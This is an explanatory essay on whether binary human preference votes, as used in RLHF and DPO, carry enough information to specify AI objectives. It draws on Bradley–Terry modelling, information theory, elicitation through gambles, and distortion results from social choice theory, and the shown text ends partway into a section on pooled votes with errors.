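# Do Binary Votes Carry Enough Information to Specify AI Objectives?

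## How human judgments become an AI system's objective

Elicitation means getting people to state what they want in a form that others can record and use. Elections and market research depend on it, and since the late 2010s the training of AI systems has too. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first acquires its abilities by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. After that stage it can produce helpful answers, but also rude or false ones. Developers therefore tune it further toward an objective, meaning a target they can measure. Much of that target comes from people's judgments of the model's answers.

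Many of these people reply with a binary vote, which is either a yes or no on one answer or a choice of the better of two answers, called a pairwise comparison. Votes are quick and inexpensive to collect, and models tuned on them have done well. Critics argue that votes leave out much of what a person thinks about the answers, and that developers should ask for more. It helps to know what happens to a vote after someone casts it when judging that argument.

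### From a vote to a tuned model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin. Answer A is stiff and a little clumsy, but it correctly warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding. Answer B is friendly and tidy, but it wrongly says that taking both for a few days is fine. An annotator, a person the developer pays or asks to judge outputs, picks A. The developer stores the question, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but not the annotator's reason for the choice.

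Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such records to tune a language model. The developer first trains a separate reward model to give each answer a single score, so that the scores match the annotators' choices. Further training then adjusts the language model to write answers that score well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, which yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The reward model then scored new answers from the language model, and an algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving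 too far from the starting model.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. These comparisons relied on the same kind of judgment as the training, so they could not have exposed anything that those judgments missed. But the contractors also checked for invented facts on tasks where the prompt supplied all the material, and found them in 21% of InstructGPT's answers, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

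Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) train the language model directly on the stored pairs. Training raises the probability that the model writes the preferred answer and lowers the probability of the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get the largest corrections.

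### From choices to scores

RLHF and DPO both need a rule that connects choices to scores. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that someone picks A over B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 2.2 points above B, exp(−2.2) is about 0.11, and the formula gives 1/1.11, or 90%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102.2 and 100 give the same 90% as scores of 2.2 and 0.

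Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from votes. The developer adjusts the reward model to make the recorded votes as likely as possible. Annotators never state the size of a score gap, so the developer infers it from how often people choose one answer over the other, in this pair and in similar ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation, because real votes also reflect fatigue, expertise and disagreement about values.

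The size of the gap matters because the tuning stage uses it. In the idealized solution in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), tuning multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by exp(β × gap), where β is how hard the developer pushes toward high scores. With a gap of 2.2, the odds of A grow ninefold when β is 1 and more than 700-fold when β is 3. Halpern and colleagues warn that tuning can turn errors that look minor in the reward model into large ones.

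### Objectives in writing

Developers also set objectives in plain prose. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave, with rules, defaults and worked examples. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents it as a target for training and evaluation, and says the company's models do not yet fully match it. One reason is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the values and behavior the company intends for its model Claude. According to Fortune (2026), Claude critiques and revises its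 own responses against these principles during training, so Anthropic does not rely on human feedback alone.

Votes supply only part of the objective and should be judged accordingly. But even with written documents, developers still need to elicit human judgments. OpenAI argues that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on value judgments that intelligence alone cannot settle. Somebody has to make those judgments, and Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself the product of weighing people's preferences over principles. Some organizations even put statements about AI behavior to a public vote.

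### One question in nine formats

The table lists nine ways to ask an annotator to judge the two warfarin answers, with the number of possible replies to each.

| Format | Question to the annotator | One possible reply | Number of possible replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Is answer A acceptable? | Yes | 2 |
| Pairwise comparison | Which answer is better? | A | 2 |
| Graded comparison | Which is better, and is it negligibly, slightly, clearly or much better? | A, much better | 8 |
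| 1–5 rating | How good is answer A? | 4 | 5 |
| Ratings on several qualities | How good is A on accuracy, on safety and on clarity, from 1 to 5 each? | 5, 5, 2 | 125 |
| Ranking | In what order would you put A, B and three further answers? | A, D, C, E, B | 120 |
| Price | How many whole dollars, from 0 to 100, would you pay to get A instead of B? | $40 | 101 |
| Written reason | Why is A better? | B could lead to a serious bleed | No fixed number |
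| Discussion | Which is better, now that you have questioned a pharmacist and heard the rest of the group? | A, with reasons and dissents | No fixed number |

Pairwise comparisons dominate in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to their simplicity and their close fit with probability formulas such as Bradley–Terry. They also suit human judges, because people can recognize a good answer more easily than they can explain what makes it good.

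The formats differ in both the kind and the amount of information they hold. Ordinal information gives only the order of items, for example that A is better than B. Cardinal information also gives the size of the gaps between them. Pairwise comparisons and rankings of any length are purely ordinal. Graded comparisons add some information about the gaps, since "much better" marks a wider gap than "slightly better", but they don't specify how many times wider.

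Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that an answer rated 5 on a five-point scale is not five times as good as one rated 1. They propose asking annotators for prices instead, a measure economists call willingness to pay, on the grounds that five dollars is worth five times as much as one. That holds only if each dollar has the same value to the annotator, which Whitfill and Slocum assume. Because people also differ in how freely they spend, Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's prices by the spread of that annotator's answers. The annotators in their study only stated what they would pay and did not spend any money.

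### Counting the information

Information theory lets us compare the formats by how many bits a reply can carry. One bit is the information in a yes/no answer when both answers are equally likely. A reply chosen from N possibilities can carry at most log2 N bits. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves a version of this limit for a developer who uses test results to pick the best of several trained models, so choosing among eight models introduces at most three bits.

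Human answers can carry only a little information. A binary vote carries at most 1 bit, a five-point rating 2.3, and a graded comparison with eight possible replies 3. Whole-dollar prices up to 100 carry at most 6.7 bits, a ranking of five items 6.9, and three five-point ratings together 7.0. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but many of them follow from the others. There are only 362,880 ways to order nine items, so the ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. This dependence between pairs caused a practical problem for Ouyang and colleagues, whose reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent data points. They had to keep all the pairs from one prompt together.

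A binary vote can carry at most one bit, and actual votes often carry less. If a share q of annotators choose A, a vote carries on average −q log2 q − (1−q) log2 (1−q) bits, which *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) defines as binary entropy. An even split gives the full bit, while a 90–10 split gives only about 0.47 bits because most of the votes are predictable.

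These numbers do not measure how useful a vote is. Suppose the annotators know nothing about warfarin, fail to notice that the two answers conflict on a matter of safety, and pick at random. The votes split 50–50, so each one carries a full bit but no information about which answer is better. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves this in a model of annotators with limited attention. An even split can mean that two answers are close in value, or that the difference is large but hard to see, and the votes alone cannot distinguish the two cases. In the same model, when attention is low, halving it cuts the information about value in each vote to roughly a quarter. Collecting more inattentive votes is then a poor substitute for collecting fewer careful ones.

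A lopsided vote carries less information than an even split but can be more valuable. If nine pharmacists in ten pick A, each vote carries only 0.47 bits, which is plenty to decide which answer a patient should see. A price has room for 6.7 bits whether the annotator thinks hard about the figure or makes it up. Counting bits can prove that a format is too small to hold some piece of information, but it takes experiments to show that a larger format holds anything useful.

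### Three things a vote can lose

The general complaint is older than the current debate over training data. In *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023), Schneier uses "lossy bottlenecks", a term he coined with the AI researcher Tantum Collins, for places where a system reduces people's complex wishes to a few options. A restaurant menu limits diners with varied tastes to a few dozen of the many dishes the kitchen could make. A ballot is another example, because a citizen who cares about some issues more than others still has to choose between two candidates, or perhaps five. Schneier hopes that AI systems could take in people's wishes in far more detail, though he calls the political version science fiction for now. He grants that such bottlenecks have been necessary to operate at scale, that detailed records of people's views raise serious privacy problems, and that human deliberation must continue.

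Critics of AI training object that binary votes lose three kinds of information: how strong the annotator's preference was, which qualities the annotator weighed, and who the annotator was. A remedy for one loss may not help with the others.

**Preference strength** is how much better a person finds one item than another. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of two models compared on three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 units to the user. The other is better on the remaining two prompts, by 0.2 units each. Each improvement counts as one win, so the second model wins two to one, although the first does far more good. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that no method using only ordinal comparisons can always find the model people would most want. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) reach a similar conclusion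 even for unlimited, error-free comparisons. They still call votes cheap and scalable, and think the damage falls mainly on training for complex reasoning, where RLHF has a weaker record than in teaching models to follow instructions or behave safely.

Part of this loss happens after the annotator answers. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, note that datasets increasingly record grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Training methods built for binary choices either ignore these grades or incorporate them using numbers that developers choose by hand.

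A vote also doesn't record which qualities the annotator weighed. Someone might pick answer A for its accuracy, its caution or its brevity, and the stored record would be identical. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that annotators in early work often just selected the best output, without finer criteria. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore follow the instructions both times and give opposite votes on the same pair of answers. The contractors also rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes/no questions about it, including whether it contained harmful advice or invented facts, but the reward model was trained only on the rankings. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models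 of RLHF Annotation*, recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and designing a process for each.

The objective also depends on **who is answering**. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard reward modeling treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result reflected the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than human values in general. Halpern and colleagues also point out that if each person casts one vote and the total comes out even, the developer cannot tell whether everyone is indifferent or two camps hold strong and opposite views.

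Developers can reduce this loss and still use binary votes. They can store an annotator's ID number beside each vote with almost no extra effort, and collect several votes from the same person.

The importance of who answered depends on why the developer asked. Coyne describes three roles for annotators. They may stand in for the developer, applying its policy to cases it has no time to judge. They may supply evidence, as pharmacists would about warfarin. Or they may hold some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public would when deciding how a chatbot ought to behave. If 60 of 100 annotators pick A, the developer can give the reward model either "A" or "60%". Coyne thinks "A" will often do for stand-ins, since their disagreements are mostly error. If the aim is to find out what a community believes, the percentage is better, because the split is part of what the developer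 wants to learn. Where annotators have authority, majority rule is a natural starting point, but Coyne holds that choosing between "A" and "60%" takes further moral argument about fairness and legitimacy.

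## What can be recovered from one person's choices

Whitfill and Slocum prove that a single annotator's votes can leave a developer unable to tell which of two models is better, even if the annotator shares the developer's values and never makes a mistake. But their result applies to one kind of binary question, and other binary questions avoid the problem.

### Identical votes, opposite preferences

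A developer wants the model whose answers are worth the most across all prompts together, but the annotator only votes between two answers to the same prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method relying on such votes, including RLHF and DPO, can find the best available model for every possible preference between models.

Their medical example shows why. Suppose two organizations are choosing between model A, which makes the medical fix, and model B, which improves the style of two other answers. A hospital values the medical fix at 100 and each style fix at 0.2, as before. A publisher uses the chatbot only to draft fiction, so it values the medical fix at 0.3.

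| | Medical fix (model A) | First style fix (model B) | Second style fix (model B) | Votes | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | A, B, B | A, by 100 to 0.4 |
| Publisher | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | A, B, B | B, by 0.4 to 0.3 |

The hospital and the publisher prefer the same answer on every prompt, so their annotators cast identical votes. A training method therefore has no basis for treating the two differently. If it picks A, it fails the publisher, and if it picks B, it fails the hospital. More votes don't help, because an annotator who never errs repeats the same three answers. The published proof uses two prompts instead of three but is otherwise the same.

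The theorem shows that no method always works, but some methods could still work most of the time. If every improvement were worth about the same, counting wins would pick the right model. Zhao and colleagues treat a language model as a set of m problem-solving strategies, and tuning as learning which strategy to use on which question. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit of what the method picks. When the questions far outnumber the strategies, distortion grows at least in proportion to the square root of m, even with unlimited error-free votes.

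Standard RLHF undervalues strategies that are reliably good but seldom the best. In an example like those Zhao and colleagues give, a model must use one strategy for three questions. Strategy A is worth 1, 1 and 0 on them, strategy B is worth 0, 0 and 1, and strategy C is worth 0.9 every time. C has the highest total, 2.7 against 2 for A. But C comes second on every question and wins three pairwise comparisons, while A wins four, so standard RLHF favors A. Zhao and colleagues think RLHF undervalues checking and correcting one's own reasoning in the same way. The habit helps over many problems, but on any one problem a direct answer that is also correct looks better.

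### Building a scale from mistakes

The theorem assumes votes without errors. Real annotators make errors, and these can reveal the very information that perfect votes leave out.

In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked out how to measure the distance between two items from one person's repeated choices. When someone is asked repeatedly which of two objects is heavier, their impression of each weight varies a little from trial to trial, so they sometimes pick the lighter object. They do this more often when the weights are closer, so the error rate measures the distance between them. Thurstone assumed that the impressions follow a normal bell curve, and soon applied the method to attitudes, which have no physical weight to check against. The Bradley–Terry model uses a slightly different curve for the same purpose.

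Turned around, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the share p of votes that an answer wins into a gap between scores:

gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 90% win rate implies a gap of 2.2 points, and a 99% win rate implies a gap of ln 99, or 4.6. The gaps also add up, so the model can predict one win rate from two others. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, then A should be 4.4 points above C and beat it 98.8% of the time.

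If the hospital's annotator made errors in this pattern, each style fix would win about 55% of repeated votes and the medical fix would win nearly all of them. At the publisher, the medical fix would win only 57%. The two sets of votes would no longer match, so the developer could tell which model each organization needs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that such choice probabilities determine every difference in value. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) concludes that these noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones, but warns that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data.

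Both conditions are hard to meet. Ten wins in a row happen about 35% of the time when the true win rate is 90%, and about 90% of the time when it is 99%, so ten votes can't reliably distinguish a gap of 2.2 from one of 4.6. The method fails almost entirely for larger gaps. An annotator who sees a gap of 10 would make an error about once in 22,000 votes, so a thousand votes would look the same whether the gap was 10 or 100. For this reason, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing answers with fairly similar scores. A developer could in principle measure a large gap through a series of intermediate answers, but at 2.2 points per step, a gap of 100 would take about 45 steps.

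### Why a spelling fix can score as high as a safety fix

The formula also works only if errors become rarer because the stakes grow, and not for some other reason. In a counterexample from Whitfill and Slocum, two answers are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will pick the clean one. Nearly everyone who knows the subject will also pick accurate health information over dangerous advice. If people choose the better answer 99% of the time in both cases, Bradley–Terry gives both pairs a gap of 4.6.

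The spelling fix wins so consistently because it is easy to see and has no drawback to weigh against it. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) builds a theory of choice around this point, in which how consistently someone chooses depends on the difference in value between the options divided by how dissimilar they are. Comparisons are easiest when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect.

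One of their examples compares phone plans. Plan X costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte, plan X′ costs $32 plus $1.60, and plan Y costs $10.95 plus $4.45. Someone who uses 11 gigabytes a month would pay $48.95 on X, $49.60 on X′ and $59.90 on Y, so both X and X′ save more than $10 compared with Y. It is easy to see that X beats Y, since X costs five cents more a month but a dollar less per gigabyte, whereas choosing between X′ and Y takes arithmetic. People would therefore pick X over Y more reliably than X′ over Y, and under Bradley–Terry that difference would imply a larger benefit for X.

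Shubatt and Yang tested the theory on large sets of choices between products, gambles and delayed payments. When the same question came up twice, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on the hardest comparisons than on the easiest. Closeness in value and differences between people could not fully explain this. So errors carry some information about strength of preference, but they also depend on how easy the options are to compare.

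Zhao and colleagues argue that to correct for this, a developer would have to know beforehand how annotators' errors relate to value, and that even this knowledge might not help. Suppose an annotator picks A over B with probability vA / (vA + vB), where vA and vB are the values of the answers. Answers worth 2 and 1 then split the votes two to one, and so do answers worth 200 and 100. These votes fit Bradley–Terry perfectly if each score is the logarithm of the value, so a good fit would not reveal the problem. Zhao and colleagues prove that with such annotators, distortion can grow at least in proportion to m, the number of strategies.

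Habits can also be mistaken for preferences. In Xing's model, inattentive annotators fall back on defaults, such as favoring short answers or familiar formats. A set of scores can fit votes based on a consistent default as well as it fits votes based on considered judgment. The learned ranking is then wrong wherever the default outweighs the part of the real difference that the annotator noticed. Xing proves that, without further assumptions, it is impossible to separate value, attention and defaults using the votes alone.

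### Cycles, near-duplicates and single votes

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one score, which places all the answers on a line, but people's choices may not fit on one. Ten answers form 45 pairs, each with its own win rate. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) points out that the model has only n − 1 free parameters for n items, so for ten answers it must reproduce all 45 win rates from nine parameters. It can't represent someone who usually picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

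Xing's exact test converts each win rate into a gap and adds the gaps around every loop of comparisons, counting a gap as negative when the loop runs from the worse item to the better. A set of scores fits if and only if every loop totals zero. Choices can fail this test without forming a cycle. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) discusses a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. The first two rates imply gaps of 1.66 and 0.32, so KitKat should beat Fruit Snacks about 88% of the time rather than 61%.

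One explanation is that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit. Another is that people's tastes differ, since the experiment pooled many people's choices. Si shows that four groups with fixed and perfectly consistent tastes would produce the same three rates. A researcher would need many repeated choices from each person to tell which explanation is right, and Si notes that such data are rarely feasible to collect.

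Researchers can put repeated questions to AI judges more easily than to people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, found cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in 4.7% of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four smaller or older models on summaries of 30 documents. It found no cycles for the typical document, and most of those it did find came from a few documents whose summaries differed only subtly. Such cycles mostly scramble the order of nearly tied answers, so they do less damage than giving a spelling fix the same score as a safety fix.

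Training produces scores even when no set of scores fits the person's choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training finds the closest available fit, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The developer's choice of which pairs to show can therefore change the scores.

Adding near-duplicate answers can reverse a ranking even when nobody's tastes change. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) builds on the finding that standard reward training ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others, provided that annotators compare every pair equally often. In the snack data, Fruit Snacks average 40.5% and M&M's 37%, so Fruit Snacks score higher even though they lose to M&M's head to head. If two more fruit snacks that nobody can tell from the first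 are added, Fruit Snacks rise to about 45%, but M&M's rise to 47.5% and overtake them.

Halpern and colleagues explain that this matters for chatbots because a language model's answers to one prompt often cluster around a few styles. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, and prove that this weighting makes the scores stable. Duplicates do little harm if there is only one annotator, that person's choices fit the formula exactly, and every pair has enough votes.

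A reward model learns from similar pairs together, so a thousand votes on a thousand similar pairs can partly stand in for a thousand votes on one pair. This weakens Whitfill and Slocum's objection that training sets typically hold only one vote for each pair, which is too few to estimate a win rate. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proves that the estimated scores approach the true ones, up to a constant, as comparisons accumulate across the range of answers. The proof assumes that annotators follow the formula. More data can therefore solve the problem of single votes, but it can't separate the spelling fix from the safety fix if both win 99% of the time.

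### Binary questions that do reveal strength

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem applies to choices between two answers to the same prompt. A developer can avoid its limits without asking anyone for a number.

One way to learn more from a person's choices is to ask about several prompts at once: "Would you rather have the medical fix, or both style fixes?" The hospital picks the medical fix and the publisher picks the style fixes, so one vote from each identifies the right model for them.

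This works because the person now judges which whole model is better, which is what the developer wants to know. Whitfill and Slocum prove that anyone whose preferences between models meet four consistency conditions behaves as if they gave every answer a value and added the values up. Choices between models determine those values except for a common unit and a separate zero point for each prompt, neither of which affects which model is best. But comparing whole models is difficult in practice. Annotators in one of their experiments could compare models that differed on three prompts, but Whitfill and Slocum suspect that choosing between two full chatbots might take someone weeks.

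Another way is to offer a gamble. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how choices between gambles reveal the sizes of the gaps between outcomes. Their theorem uses the same four conditions:

- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity:** the preferences contain no cycles.
- **Continuity:** if x is better than y and y is better than z, some mix of x and z is exactly as good as y.
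- **Independence:** someone who prefers x to y also prefers a coin flip between x and z to a coin flip between y and z.

A person meets these conditions if and only if they rank gambles by expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results (*Beyond Scalar Rewards*, 2025).

Suppose the developer asks: "Would you rather have one style fix for certain, or a 50% chance of the medical fix and otherwise nothing?" The gamble is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to the hospital, which values the style fix at 0.2, so the hospital takes the gamble. The gamble is worth only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the publisher, so the publisher takes the style fix. Anyone who accepts this gamble values the medical fix at more than two style fixes, which is enough for the developer to choose between A and B.

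Further questions can measure the gap more closely. At a 1% chance, the gamble is worth 1 to the hospital, which still accepts. At 0.1%, it is worth only 0.1, and the hospital declines. These two answers show that the medical fix is worth between 100 and 1,000 style fixes, and the true figure is 500.

Neither answer depended on the hospital's annotator making mistakes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) likewise notes that error-free choices between definite outcomes reveal only an order, whereas choices between gambles can reveal cardinal values. Each reply about a gamble still carries at most one bit, like an ordinary vote. The limit that Whitfill and Slocum found therefore comes from what the annotator is comparing, and increasing the number of possible replies is only one way past it. Gambles are realistic in this setting because language models choose their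 words partly at random. For example, a model that answers the warfarin question correctly half the time is a gamble.

However, people may not meet the four conditions. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes that continuity excludes lexicographic preferences, in which one concern takes absolute priority over another. A hospital that would accept no loss of safety for any gain in style would take the gamble however small the probability, so no finite number describes its preference.

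People also misjudge gambles differently depending on what they are asked. When Shubatt and Yang asked what guaranteed payment would be as good as a gamble, people seemed to give small probabilities too much weight. The bias reversed when they asked what probability would make a gamble as good as a guaranteed payment. Shubatt and Yang attribute both patterns to a pull toward the middle of whatever scale people answer on. A developer who asked "What chance of the medical fix would be as good as one style fix?" would probably get too high a figure, and so underestimate the medical fix's value.

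In Shubatt and Yang's model, a direct choice between two options has random errors but no such bias. That is a reason to present the gamble as a binary vote, repeated if necessary, rather than ask for a break-even number. However, their evidence comes from choices about money, and Whitfill and Slocum leave gambles over chatbot answers to future work.

### Choosing the next question

The 0.1% question was useful because the hospital had already accepted the gamble at 1%. A developer can also choose each question in light of earlier answers to learn how much weight someone gives to different qualities.

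Suppose that an answer's value is w × accuracy + (1 − w) × clarity, and that the annotator's true w is 0.7. The developer first offers a choice between one extra point of accuracy and one extra point of clarity. The annotator picks accuracy, so w is above 0.5. The next choice is between one point of accuracy and three of clarity. The annotator picks clarity, so w is below 0.75. The third is between three points of accuracy and five of clarity. The annotator picks accuracy, so w is above 0.625. Each choice halves the remaining range for w, and after ten choices the range is less than 0.001 wide.

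*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) extends this to any number of qualities. With m qualities and error-free replies, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to m × log(√m / ε), where ε is the acceptable error in the weights. Finding five weights to within 0.05 takes about 20 questions if each question exactly halves the remaining range.

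If the questions are badly chosen, the votes may contain no information about the weights. When one answer is better on every quality, an error-free annotator picks it whatever weights they hold, and Ge and colleagues prove that no method can recover the weights from any number of such votes. They also show that a method can learn to predict error-free votes of the kind it trained on without finding the right weights. A reward model that predicts new votes well may therefore still make the wrong trade-off when accuracy and clarity conflict.

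This efficiency requires the developer to know which qualities matter and to produce pairs with the right trade-offs between them. The most useful questions are also close calls, which real annotators often get wrong. Ge and colleagues deal with errors by asking the same question many times and taking the majority reply. The number of repeats needed grows with the inverse square of the annotator's edge over a coin flip, so an annotator who is right 51% of the time needs about 100 times as many repeats as one who is right 60% of the time.

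*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) reports that finding the best series of questions is computationally intractable in general, but that picking the most informative question at each step works well. With this approach, the developer must have each answer before choosing the next question, which is awkward for anyone who wants to send thousands to contractors at once. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a study of teaching robots, also accounts for inattention. Its method treats a quality the person ignored as absent from that comparison, and directs later questions toward the weights that are still uncertain.

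Which questions are efficient also depends on the goal. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) describes a method for finding the best option. It assigns votes to each pair in proportion to their variance, p × (1 − p), where p is the win rate. An evenly matched pair gets a weight of 0.25 and a pair with a 90% win rate gets 0.09. This makes sense for finding a winner, since a few votes are enough to show which option wins a lopsided pair. But a developer who wants to know whether the gap is 2.2 or 4.6 needs many votes on that pair.

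Developers may not need to measure many gaps. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that distortion can be kept below a fixed limit with a number of cardinal answers that grows only with the square of log m, where m is the number of strategies. They suggest that annotators could flag especially poor answers or state the size of particular preferences. Gambles could also reveal these sizes, since seven error-free binary replies can locate a break-even probability to within one percentage point.

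## What is lost when many people's votes are pooled

Preference datasets usually hold a few votes from each of many people, and the developer adds the votes together. Even if every vote is honest and free of errors, the total can favor an answer that does less good, because people with a slight preference can outvote people with a strong one.

Suppose a charity for people with sight loss is choosing whether its chatbot should present information as a diagram or as plain text. Sixty percent of the users are sighted relatives, who value the diagram at 0.6 and the text at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40% use screen readers, which can't read the diagram, so they value the diagram at 0 and the text at 1. In an error-free vote, the diagram wins by 60% to 40%. But its average benefit is only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36, while the text's is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70.

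Mistakes can correct this result. Suppose each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with an added number T that sets how reliably people pick the option they value more:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−T × (vA − vB)))

Here vA and vB are one person's values for the two options. Researchers often call T the temperature, although here a higher T means fewer errors. At a temperature of 5, a relative picks A only 62% of the time, because they value A only 0.1 more than B. A screen-reader user picks B more than 99% of the time. A's share of all votes falls to about 38%, so B wins.

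Unlike the screen-reader users' votes, the relatives' votes mostly cancel out. Errors therefore give more weight to people with more at stake, even though nobody stated a number and each person voted only once. At a temperature of 50, the relatives pick A 99% of the time, so their votes stop canceling and A wins again with almost 60%. The winner changes at a temperature of about 16.

Still more errors would make the count more faithful, but the lead would be harder to distinguish from chance. The Bradley–Terry curve is almost a straight line for small gaps, so at low temperatures an option's lead depends only on its average advantage. But the lead also shrinks, and at a temperature of 0.1, B would win by only 50.8% to 49.2%. The charity would then need about 14,000 votes for B's lead to reach two standard errors, a common test of whether a result is more than chance, compared with about 65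 at a temperature of 5.

### Distortion and the size of a ballot

*The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2006) introduced distortion, the worst-case ratio that the previous section used for a single judge. In the charity's error-free vote, the best achievable average benefit is 0.70 and the winner's is 0.36, a ratio of 1.9, but the ratio can be much higher. If the relatives valued A at 0.01 and B at 0, A would still win, with an average benefit of 0.006 against 0.4 for B, a ratio of 67. This ratio grows without limit as the value they place on A approaches zero.

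To rule out such cases, researchers often assume that each person's values add up to 1 across all the options. With two options, the distortion of an error-free vote is then at most 3. At least half the voters value the winner at 0.5 or more, so its average value is at least 0.25. The loser's average value is therefore at most 0.75, which is three times 0.25.

More options make the problem worse, and richer ballots can reduce it. In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues (2019) worked out the least distortion a voting rule can achieve with a given number of bits from each voter. They assume that voters answer without error and that each voter's values for the options add up to 1. The table gives the number of bits for 100 options and how fast distortion grows with the number of options, m.

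| What each voter reports | Bits for 100 options | Growth of distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the rule picks at random | 0 | m |
| The favorite | 6.6 | m² |
| The favorite, and which of two ranges its value falls in | 7.6 | m^1.5 |
| A full ranking | 525 | m², or at least √m if the rule can pick partly at random |
| A rough value for every option, in eight ranges | 300 | None |

Counting favorites has a worse guarantee than picking an option at random. With 100 options, the winner may be the first choice of only about 1% of voters, each of whom values it at 0.01, for an average benefit of 0.0001. One extra bit about how much each voter values their favorite improves the guarantee noticeably. A full ranking takes about 80 times as many bits as naming a favorite. But if the rule must pick a single winner without using chance, its distortion (the worst-case ratio of the best option's average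 benefit to the winner's) still grows as fast with the number of options as it does when only favorites are counted.

Ballots that report rough values do better than rankings while using fewer bits. In Mandal and colleagues' method, voters report which range an option's value falls in. The lowest range covers everything below 1/10,000, and the top of each higher range is about four times its bottom. The method adds up the tops of the ranges reported for each option and picks the option with the largest total. Many of the bits in a ranking record the exact order of options that are worth almost nothing, whereas this ballot records which options are worth a lot.

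If every voter gets the same fixed question, such a ballot needs a number of bits at least proportional to m/d² to achieve a distortion of d, where m is the number of options. Keeping distortion constant therefore takes longer ballots as the number of options grows. This matters little when voters compare two chatbot answers, but a language model can write a practically unlimited number of answers to one prompt.

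### One vote each from people who make mistakes

The charity's case suggests that errors make pooled votes more informative than these results imply. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much these errors help. They assume that each person's values lie between 0 and 1, and everyone follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the same temperature but their own values. Each person casts one vote on a random pair, and the developer can collect votes from as many people as it likes.

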